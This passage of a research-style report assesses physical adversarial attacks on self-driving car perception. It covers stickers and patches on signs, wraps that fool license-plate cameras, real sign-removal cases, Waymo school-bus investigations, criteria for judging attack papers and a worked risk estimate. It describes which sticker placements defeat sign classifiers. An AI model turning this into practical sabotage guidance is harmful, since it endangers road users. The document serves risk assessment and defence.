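| Covering the sign | A trash bag and tape | A bag on a post | Defeats any sign reader | Everyone at the junction |
| Turning the sign on its post | A wrench | What looks like wind or collision damage | Defeats most sign readers | Everyone at the junction |
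| Putting up a counterfeit | A replica sign and a post | An official-looking sign | Should work on any car that reads stop signs | Everyone, mainly through needless braking |

The simple methods are cheaper and more reliable. Their drawback, for some attackers, is that they also affect human drivers.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) agree with the skeptics that an attack is contrived if the attacker has an easier option. But they grant that covering or knocking over a stop sign would probably fool some people too.

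Their own patches failed completely. The team placed printed patches around a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, filmed it from a drone, mostly at 400 feet, and ran the video through four versions of Faster R-CNN. They caution that the tests were not comprehensive and that they judged some results by eye. The car-roof patches of Du and colleagues, described earlier, did work, but the camera was much lower.

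### Two missing signs

One evening in September 1977 in Utah, Kelly Hallett and a friend bent a stop sign over until it was parallel to the ground. At about nine the next morning, Betty Jean Carley drove into the junction, and another car hit hers from the side. She died a few hours later. A court convicted Hallett of negligent homicide. He argued that Carley's speed had caused the crash, but the Utah Supreme Court rejected this in *State v. Hallett* (1980), reasoning that she would have obeyed the sign if it had been upright.

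In a better-known case, it is less clear how the sign came down. On the night of February 7, 1996, a truck hit a car at a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and killed the three 18-year-olds in the car. Investigators found the junction's stop sign on the ground. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter. They had admitted stealing about 20 other signs nearby but always denied touching this one.

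In *Miller v. State* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing argument. The court noted that no direct evidence connected the defendants with the sign. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges that May, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. The registry also reports that a witness saw a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash and found the sign on the ground when he returned after lunch. The missing sign contributed to three deaths, but nobody has proved that anyone stole it.

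In the Florida case, at least 11 people testified that they had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash and had not reported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997). This weakens the argument that a sticker would last longer than a fallen sign because it is less obvious.

The motives in these cases were also closer to thrill-seeking than sabotage. Hallett's group was out for mischief after drinking, and one of the Florida defendants said they took signs "for a rush". Half of the potential jurors in the Florida trial raised a hand when asked if they had ever taken a road sign. Making an adversarial sticker takes more work than stealing a sign and doesn't provide a souvenir.

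Some people want to disrupt driverless cars, and they have used simple methods. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

### What a sticker offers that a bag does not

The best reason to choose a sticker is to affect only some vehicles. Someone who wants to discredit a driverless taxi company, for example, may not want to kill other motorists. A sticker leaves the sign readable to human drivers, so a crash would look like the company's fault.

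A sticker may also escape notice. In an online survey, 100 people looked at pictures of a stop-sign attack and of an attack that used dirty patches on the road, and they seemed unaware of either. However, a driverless car normally records its drives, so if it ran a stop sign, its operator would probably look at the video and find the sticker.

The other advantage is that one pattern could work on every car with the same software. In announcing the study by Wang and colleagues, UC Irvine (2025) emphasizes low-cost attacks that are easy to deploy. It also mentions that the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than 150,000 rides, apparently per week. But the study tested ordinary cars, not Waymo's, and most of its attempts to hide signs from them failed.

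Even a pattern that works on a whole fleet affects only the cars that pass an altered sign. Suppose 2,000 vehicles a day approach a stop sign and 1% of them are driverless. Removing the sign would expose all 2,000 to danger each day. A sticker that fools every driverless car would expose 20 a day, so it would take 100 days to expose as many vehicles as removing the sign does in one. To reach more cars, the attacker has to visit more signs, whereas a computer virus can spread by itself. A sticker is therefore a poor choice for causing as many crashes as possible, but it is better suited to singling out one company.

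### The incident record

Searches of news coverage and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously putting an adversarial patch on a road sign. The database does include articles about research demonstrations. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes the stop-sign stickers made by Eykholt's team, and another article covers McAfee's tape on a speed limit sign.

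Its entry on Tencent's research, *Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, was first classed as an "incident", but the editors later downgraded it to an "issue" because it did not meet the criteria for an incident. Counting all entries about adversarial attacks would therefore overstate how many had happened on the road.

The research organization MITRE keeps a separate collection of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. None of its case studies 8 to 17 involves road signs. The only printed patch among them comes from a team's test of a commercial face-identification service. The federal records found in the searches concern driverless cars and school buses, not altered signs.

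This lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried. If a sticker has no effect, nobody has a reason to report it, and if it only stops an icon from appearing on the dashboard, the driver may not notice. A road crew would clean it off like any other graffiti. To link a sticker to a crash, investigators would have to suspect it and then test it on the car's software.

Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of leading to a confirmed public report. The chance that 20 attacks would produce no reports is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 attacks, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The absence of confirmed reports is therefore evidence against frequent attacks but only weak evidence against a handful of attempts. This conclusion depends on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured. A series of driverless crashes at stickered signs would be much more likely to be noticed.

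### Where people have a reason to fool cameras

People do use computed patterns when they have something to gain. Many drivers object to Flock Safety's cameras, which read license plates and log passing vehicles. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes people trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns against the cameras.

The security researcher Bill Swearingen designed one such pattern. In August 2026, he had a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in it and driven past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand, and that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. TechSpot quoted him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* noted that this was a single test and the video was not yet out.

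Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives a fuller and less favorable account. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen said it would not save a photograph if its confidence was below 75%. The camera still detected the car when the body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. The account mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, so covering the glass may have mattered more than the pattern.

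Swearingen also told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern which beats one model often fails on others. Stop-sign stickers have the same problem.

The musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated a smaller device, a license plate decal with small dots. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, people can still read the plate, but the software often fails to recognize it as a plate and does not record it. The article gives no success rate. It also describes a Florida law covering devices that interfere with the recording of a plate, even if people can still read it.

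These cases only partly support the skeptics. Some drivers use plain barriers, as the skeptics would expect, but others want a computed pattern because an obvious cover would attract the police. Swearingen asked the public for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000. His supporters might benefit on every trip and can test a pattern on their own cars, while someone who alters a stop sign gets no comparable benefit.

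Money is another motive. MITRE reports that an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused more than $77 million in losses.

### Stickers and leaves

Damage to road signs is common. In 1997, an engineer for Hillsborough County estimated that 25% of all signs ever put up in the Tampa area are vandalized, knocked down or stolen. Signs also fade, get dirty and collect ordinary stickers.

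Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, tested how ordinary stickers affect sign recognition. They trained 11 classifiers on German road signs and digitally added stickers to photographs of five kinds of sign, matching each photograph's brightness, contrast and blur. Up to five stickers in random places, covering as much as 20% of the sign, barely reduced accuracy.

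The result changed when a program chose where to put the stickers. It tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that caused the largest error, and then added the next one. The researchers printed the designs, put them on real signs and filmed the signs while driving towards them from 50 meters away. For comparison, they did the same with the sticker method of Eykholt's team and the patch method of Brown's team. The table shows the share of frames that the classifiers classified correctly.

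| What was on the sign | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary stickers in chosen places | 1% | 3% | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| Stickers by Eykholt's method | 29% | 67% | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Patch by Brown's method | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary stickers did the most harm, although they covered the least area (18% of the sign, compared with 20% and 24%). The team concludes that hiding an important feature matters more than printing a special pattern, and attributes the partial success of Eykholt's method to where its stickers were placed. A sticker over the 3 hides the digit that distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or an 80. McAfee's piece of tape on a 35 mph sign worked in a similar way.

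The positions also worked against other models. In the digital tests, stickers placed to fool one of the classifiers, ResNet18, lowered the average accuracy of all 11 to about 30%, while Eykholt's method lowered it to about 53% at best. An attacker may therefore do better with a plain sticker in the right place than with a computed pattern, at least against classifiers.

None of the three methods caused any errors on the stop sign. The team attributes this to the sign's shape and word, which are unique in the German collection and give the classifiers several features to go by. But each field result comes from only two or three classifiers that the team picked by hand. These classifiers also only named signs, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would have missed the stop sign.

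*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) tested leaves instead of stickers. A leaf gives an attacker a good excuse, since it might have blown there from a nearby tree. Etim attacked LISA-CNN, one of the two small classifiers that Eykholt's team had attacked. The classifier misread 10 of the 15 combinations of five sign photographs and three kinds of leaf. It misread the merge and pedestrian crossing signs with every leaf, the stop sign with only the maple leaf, and the yield sign with none.

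These figures come from a search for the worst case, so they do not show how often a fallen leaf causes an error. A program tried digital leaves at a grid of positions, eight angles and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, then picked the most harmful arrangement. Leaves that land by chance should do much less harm, as the random stickers did. Still, if one sign in 10,000 had a leaf or sticker in a harmful place, a fleet that passed a million signs a day would pass 100 such signs daily.

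### False stop signs that nobody planned

Ordinary objects can also have the same effect as an appearing attack, making cars detect signs and signals that are not there. In 2020, a Tesla on Autopilot mistook a roadside Burger King logo for a stop sign and slowed to a stop, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). Nobody was hurt. Another owner filmed a Tesla mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, according to the AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*.

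A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is harder to handle, because a detector that reports a stop sign there has recognized the picture correctly. The car has to work out that the sign does not apply to it, and a single camera frame may not be enough. A picture 3 meters wide at a distance of 60 meters looks as large as a 75-centimeter sign at 15 meters. If the car can measure the distance, it can tell that the picture is too big to be a real sign. This check would also catch some appearing attacks, but not a counterfeit of normal size.

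### Driverless cars and school buses

In the United States, a stopped school bus flashes red lights and swings out a small stop sign on an arm. On October 17, 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop properly for a school bus. The opening record, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), put the number of vehicles under investigation at about 2,000.

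The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported more cases. In a message to Waymo, NHTSA cited 19 documented incidents there and asked about a software fix and a recall. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place, according to School Bus Fleet. The district knew of 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

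Waymo updated its software again on November 17 and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The violations continued. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026, after the district documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reports.

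Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that a software problem could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then keep going. If so, the car seems to have seen the bus and reacted to its signal, but then made the wrong decision. A better detector would not fix that problem, and it can happen without a sticker.

The incidents became known because the buses carry video cameras and the district reported the violations to the police. Few stop signs have a camera pointed at them, so a car that ran one because of a sticker, a leaf or a software error would be less likely to be recorded.

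### Whether ordinary fixes also stop attacks

A system that copes with ordinary damage can still fail under attack. Random stickers hardly affected Bayzidi's classifiers, but stickers in chosen places did. Tests with random damage measure average performance, not the worst case that an attacker searches for.

Bayzidi and colleagues suggest adding stickered signs to the training pictures, but they did not test this. It might also help against attackers if the stickers in those pictures were in the most harmful places. Training cannot restore a digit that a sticker covers completely, so the safest output may then be no reading. The team proposes that the system accept a reading of 30 km/h only if it can find a 3. This check would replace a wrong speed limit with a missing one, but a similar check for stop signs could make a hiding attack easier, because the attacker would only need to cover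 the required feature.

Kumar and Agarwal criticize patch research for ignoring natural image noise, and argue that handling noise and patches separately leads to shallow defenses. A filter that detects only computed patterns does not help with a sign that has fallen over.

Fixes outside the vision model are more likely to help with both problems, because they don't depend on why the sign failed. A stored map of stop signs also helps when a sign is faded or lying in the grass. Repairing signs promptly removes both leaves and computed stickers. Neither fix helps with a school bus, which can stop almost anywhere, so the car has to recognize the bus's stop signal and keep obeying it until the bus moves on.

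## How to judge a published demonstration

Some recent papers about patches on signs, vehicles and traffic lights report success rates above 90%. Whether such a rate matters in traffic depends on what the researchers tested. Grosse and Alahi reviewed this kind of work in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024) and found a critical need for more realistic tests, including tests of whole systems and of whether an attack designed for one model works on others.

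### A scale of evidence

The table arranges the kinds of evidence by how close they come to traffic.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it does not yet show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered digital image | A search can find a weakness in the model | That the pattern works after printing |
| 2. Printed pattern in a room | The pattern survives a printer and a camera | That it works in daylight and at road distances |
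| 3. Drive-by video | The errors continue as a car approaches | That the car would have acted on them |
| 4. Closed-loop test | The errors change how a complete driving system behaves | That software unknown to the attacker would behave the same way |
| 5. Unmodified commercial vehicle | The attack works on software that people use | That it works on other cars or leads to a crash |
| 6. Harm on a public road | Every safeguard failed at least once | How often this will happen |

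Many patches fail between the first two steps. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digitally computed patches lost most of their effect when printed. The detector YOLOv3 had an average confidence of 0.96 without a patch and still had 0.88 with a printed one. Faster R-CNN's average confidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Even a more careful simulation of the room may not match real results. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a lamp to change the color of the light on an indoor scene, then trained a small network to imitate the change in software. The detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the imitation, so the software greatly exaggerated the patch's effect. Rotating the patch had similar effects in both settings. Like the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues,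 this suggests that light is harder to simulate than geometry.

A paper can also describe a test as "system-level" even when the test is not closed-loop. *AD²* (2026) points out that researchers can run a complete driving system on recorded data.

Track tests have limits too. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) warns that a maker could tune a vehicle to react to standardized test dummies without making it react to pedestrians who look different. Similarly, a car that copes with one published sticker may not cope with another.

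A higher place on the scale doesn't make up for a poor experiment. One drive in a commercial car, as in the test by Jia and colleagues, can be weaker evidence than a thousand frames of well-controlled video.

### Questions to ask of any paper

1. What counts as one success? It may be a frame, a photograph or a whole drive, and the team may accept any error or only a particular one.
2. Who knew the model? A white-box result does not apply to an attacker who lacks the model. It also matters whether the team printed only the patterns that had already done best.
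3. Which distances and speeds did the team test? For a reduced print, multiply the distance by the ratio of the real sign's width to the print's width, then compare the result with the braking distance.
4. What were the light and weather? A measurement in lux is more useful than the word "daylight".
5. Did the team also test a clean sign and a random sticker? A plain or random sticker of the same size and in the same place shows how much harm comes from merely covering the sign.
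6. How many times did the team repeat the test? Separate drives and separate prints count for more than frames from one video. If an attack fails on all of *n* independent drives, the result rules out success rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, provided *n* is fairly large. Thirty failures therefore still allow a success rate of almost 10%.
7. Did the vehicle's behavior change? A missing icon, late braking and a crossed stop line are different outcomes.

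### Three recent papers

*The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) puts a computed ring around the edge of a traffic sign and leaves the symbol in the middle uncovered. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes one patch on two detectors so that it might also fool a third. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) hangs a patch under a traffic light to make a car detect a red light as green.

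| Question | Edge patches | Transferable patches | Traffic-light patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | A misread photograph | No success rate, only detector accuracy | A wrong driving decision, with no rate given |
| Knowledge of the model | Full for one classifier, none for three | Full for two detectors, none for one | Full |
| Distance and speed | 0.5 to 1.5 m from an A4 print, no vehicle | Not given for the physical tests | 1 to 7 m, speed not given |
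| Light and weather | Daylight | Varied but not measured | Clear and overcast skies |
| Controls | Clean signs, no plain ring | Plain and random patches, in digital tests only | None reported for the drives |
| Repeats | 18 photographs per type of sign | Two large photo collections, no count for physical tests | Not given |
| Vehicle's behavior | Not tested | Not tested | Changed on some approaches |

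The edge-patch paper's highest success rate, 91.95%, comes from digital images and is the best result in 100 rounds of training against a classifier the attacker knew. For the physical test, the team used another classifier, on which the digital rate had peaked at 84.09%. The printed signs fooled that classifier in 78.3% of photographs, and fooled three classifiers the attacker did not know in 43.3% to 51.7%.

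These transfer rates are high, but the team had chosen to print the patterns that transferred best. The success rate also fell with distance. For a sign 60 centimeters wide, the longest distance tested is equivalent to about 4 meters, which is far too close for a car at 30 mph to stop. The team cropped the signs out of the photographs, so the test does not show whether a detector would have found them. Testing a plain ring of the same width would have shown whether covering the sign's colored border was enough to cause the errors.

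Zhu and colleagues compared their computed patch with a white patch and a patch of random noise. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the three detectors' mean average precision was 28.3% with the computed patch, 50.5% with the white patch and 56.3% with random noise. The computed pattern therefore caused much of the drop in precision.

Only SSD was unfamiliar in that comparison, but the paper also tests other pairs, so each detector is the unfamiliar one at some point. The computed patch lowered accuracy more than a white patch did, by 20 percentage points on SSD, 12 on Faster R-CNN and 26 on YOLOv5. This is good evidence of transfer between public detectors in digital images.

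The evidence beyond digital images is much thinner. Zhu and colleagues write that the patch achieved high success rates in the physical world, but they show example pictures and give no numbers. In the driving simulator, they put patches on trucks and ran a detector on the resulting pictures, but did not test how a car would react. The digital tests also put a patch on every target object, which an attacker could not do on a street. Despite the title, the measured results belong on the first step of the scale.

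The traffic-light study goes furthest, because its patches changed how a real self-driving car drove. The test used a research car based on an Audi Q5 in a closed test area, with software that combined several cameras with tracking and a detailed map. On some approaches under an overcast sky, the software classified the red light as green and the car kept going without slowing down. Under a clear sky, the patches only slightly lowered the software's confidence.

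Closer to the light, the software sometimes switched rapidly between detecting red and green, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 meters the software always recognized the red light again, but too late for the car to stop before the stop line. A detector that recovers late can therefore still leave a car in a dangerous place.

The map gave only partial protection. It showed where to expect a traffic light, which helped the software reject false lights, but it could not show whether a light was red. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, a patch under just one of them failed because the software used the others.

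The paper's main weakness is that it does not report how many drives the team made or how many went wrong. It is also unclear about distance, since it gives a range of 1 to 7 meters but says the most reliable errors occurred farther away than the problems "below 7 m". The team knew the detector and had computed the patches using pictures of three lights in the same test area. The study shows that such an attack is possible on a complete system, but not how likely it is to succeed.

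### A worked risk estimate

Even a reliable success rate is only one part of the risk. Suppose a car that normally stops by itself approaches a stop sign. The chance that a sticker sends it into the path of another vehicle is

*P* = *A* × *W* × *F* × *B* × *C*

*A* is the chance that someone has put an adversarial sticker on the sign. *W* is the chance that the sticker hides the sign from this car's software, and *F* is the chance that the car fails to stop as a result. *B* is the chance that no backup, such as a map or a driver, catches the failure. *C* is the chance that crossing traffic is close enough to hit. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier events.

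| Link | Low | Working value | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: attempt | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Assumption |
| *W*: works on this software | 2% | 17% | 48% | Measured on two cars |
| *F*: car fails to stop | 50% | 90% | 100% | Assumption |
| *B*: no backup catches it | 2% | 20% | 100% | Assumption |
| *C*: crossing traffic | 1% | 10% | 43% | Calculated from assumed traffic |

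Nobody has measured *A*. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) took eight kinds of physical attack from 56 papers and scored how likely people are to use each one. Patches ranked among the three most likely, while a laser attack that needs about $10,000 of conspicuous equipment is less attractive. The ranking doesn't show how often any of these attacks happens.

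Wang and colleagues report 2 successes in 30 combinations, but those combinations include speed limit signs. Only 12 involved stop signs, so the relevant share for *W* is 2 in 12, or 17%. The low and high values are the 95% confidence limits for that share. These limits treat the combinations as independent, although they came from only two cars.

In those tests, an attack succeeded only if the icon never appeared, so *W* already includes the effects of tracking and sign memory. *F* covers only whether a car that never registers the sign also fails to stop, which the tests didn't measure. The car might still stop behind another car.

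*B* depends heavily on the vehicle. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply two standard car-industry methods to such attacks. They give the worst controllability rating to cars at automation Level 4 and above, which have no human driver to fall back on. They rate the risk from a crafted object as high, and the attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical access. These ratings cannot go into the formula because they are not probabilities.

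*C* can be calculated from traffic counts. If *q* vehicles an hour cross at random times and the car is in their way for *t* seconds,

*C* = 1 − exp(−*qt*/3600)

With *t* at 2 seconds, 200 crossing vehicles an hour give about 10%, 20 give 1% and 1,000 give 43%.

The working values multiply to about 3 in a billion. If 100,000 cars each approached 100 stop signs a day, they would make 3.65 billion approaches a year, and in about 11 of them a sticker would cause a car to enter the path of crossing traffic. Not all of these would be crashes, since the other driver might brake.

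The attempt rate, *A*, affects this answer most. Changing it alone from its low to its high value raises the yearly number from about 0.1 to 1,100, a factor of 10,000. The same change raises the number by a factor of about 50 for *B*, 40 for *C*, 23 for *W* and 2 for *F*. These ranges are partly guesses, but *A* would still have the largest effect if its range were 100 times narrower. The top of the range is hard to reconcile with the lack of confirmed cases, but we can't tell from the record which of the lower values is right.

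Once a sticker is on the sign, *A* no longer matters and the risk is 0.3% per approach, or about one dangerous crossing in 330. An attacker who knows the detector could do more harm. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, redesigned stickers made the car run the sign in 72% of trials on average. Replacing *W* × *F* (15%) with 72% raises the risk to 1.4% per approach. Multiplying the 72% by *W* would double-count the chance that the detector and tracker pick up the sign, because both figures already include it.

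### One software version in many cars

These averages don't show how the failures would be distributed. Suppose 1,000 cars with the same software pass one stickered sign. If each car had an independent 17% chance of missing the sign, about 170 would miss it, and the number would rarely fall outside 140 to 190.

Cars with the same software do not fail independently. In Wang's tests, each sticker worked either on all three drives or on none. If that pattern held for all 1,000 cars, there would be a five-in-six chance that none missed the sign and a one-in-six chance that all of them did. The average would still be 167, but exactly 167 cars would never miss the sign. A company that planned for a few failures at a time would be unprepared for 1,000 at one junction.

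An attacker can also choose the sticker. Two of the six stop-sign stickers worked on Car 2, so someone with access to that model who tried them in random order would find a working one after 2.3 attempts on average, and after five at most. If the results of the three drives are typical, *W* would then be close to 100% for other cars with that software. *W* might be close to zero for Car 1, where all six stickers failed, so the average of 17% is a poor estimate for either car.

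Multiplying average failure rates can even give the wrong average for the fleet. Suppose half of a fleet runs software that always misses the stickered sign, and its backup fails half the time. The other half never misses the sign, and its backup fails 2% of the time. On average, the software misses the sign 50% of the time and the backup fails 26% of the time, which multiply to 13%. But the first half of the fleet fails on 50% of approaches and the second half on none, so the true average is 25%.

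The remedy is to calculate the whole chain separately for each software version, then weight the results by each version's share of the traffic. Every update that affects sign reading requires a new calculation, because it could make a whole fleet immune to a sticker already on the road or vulnerable to one that had never worked.
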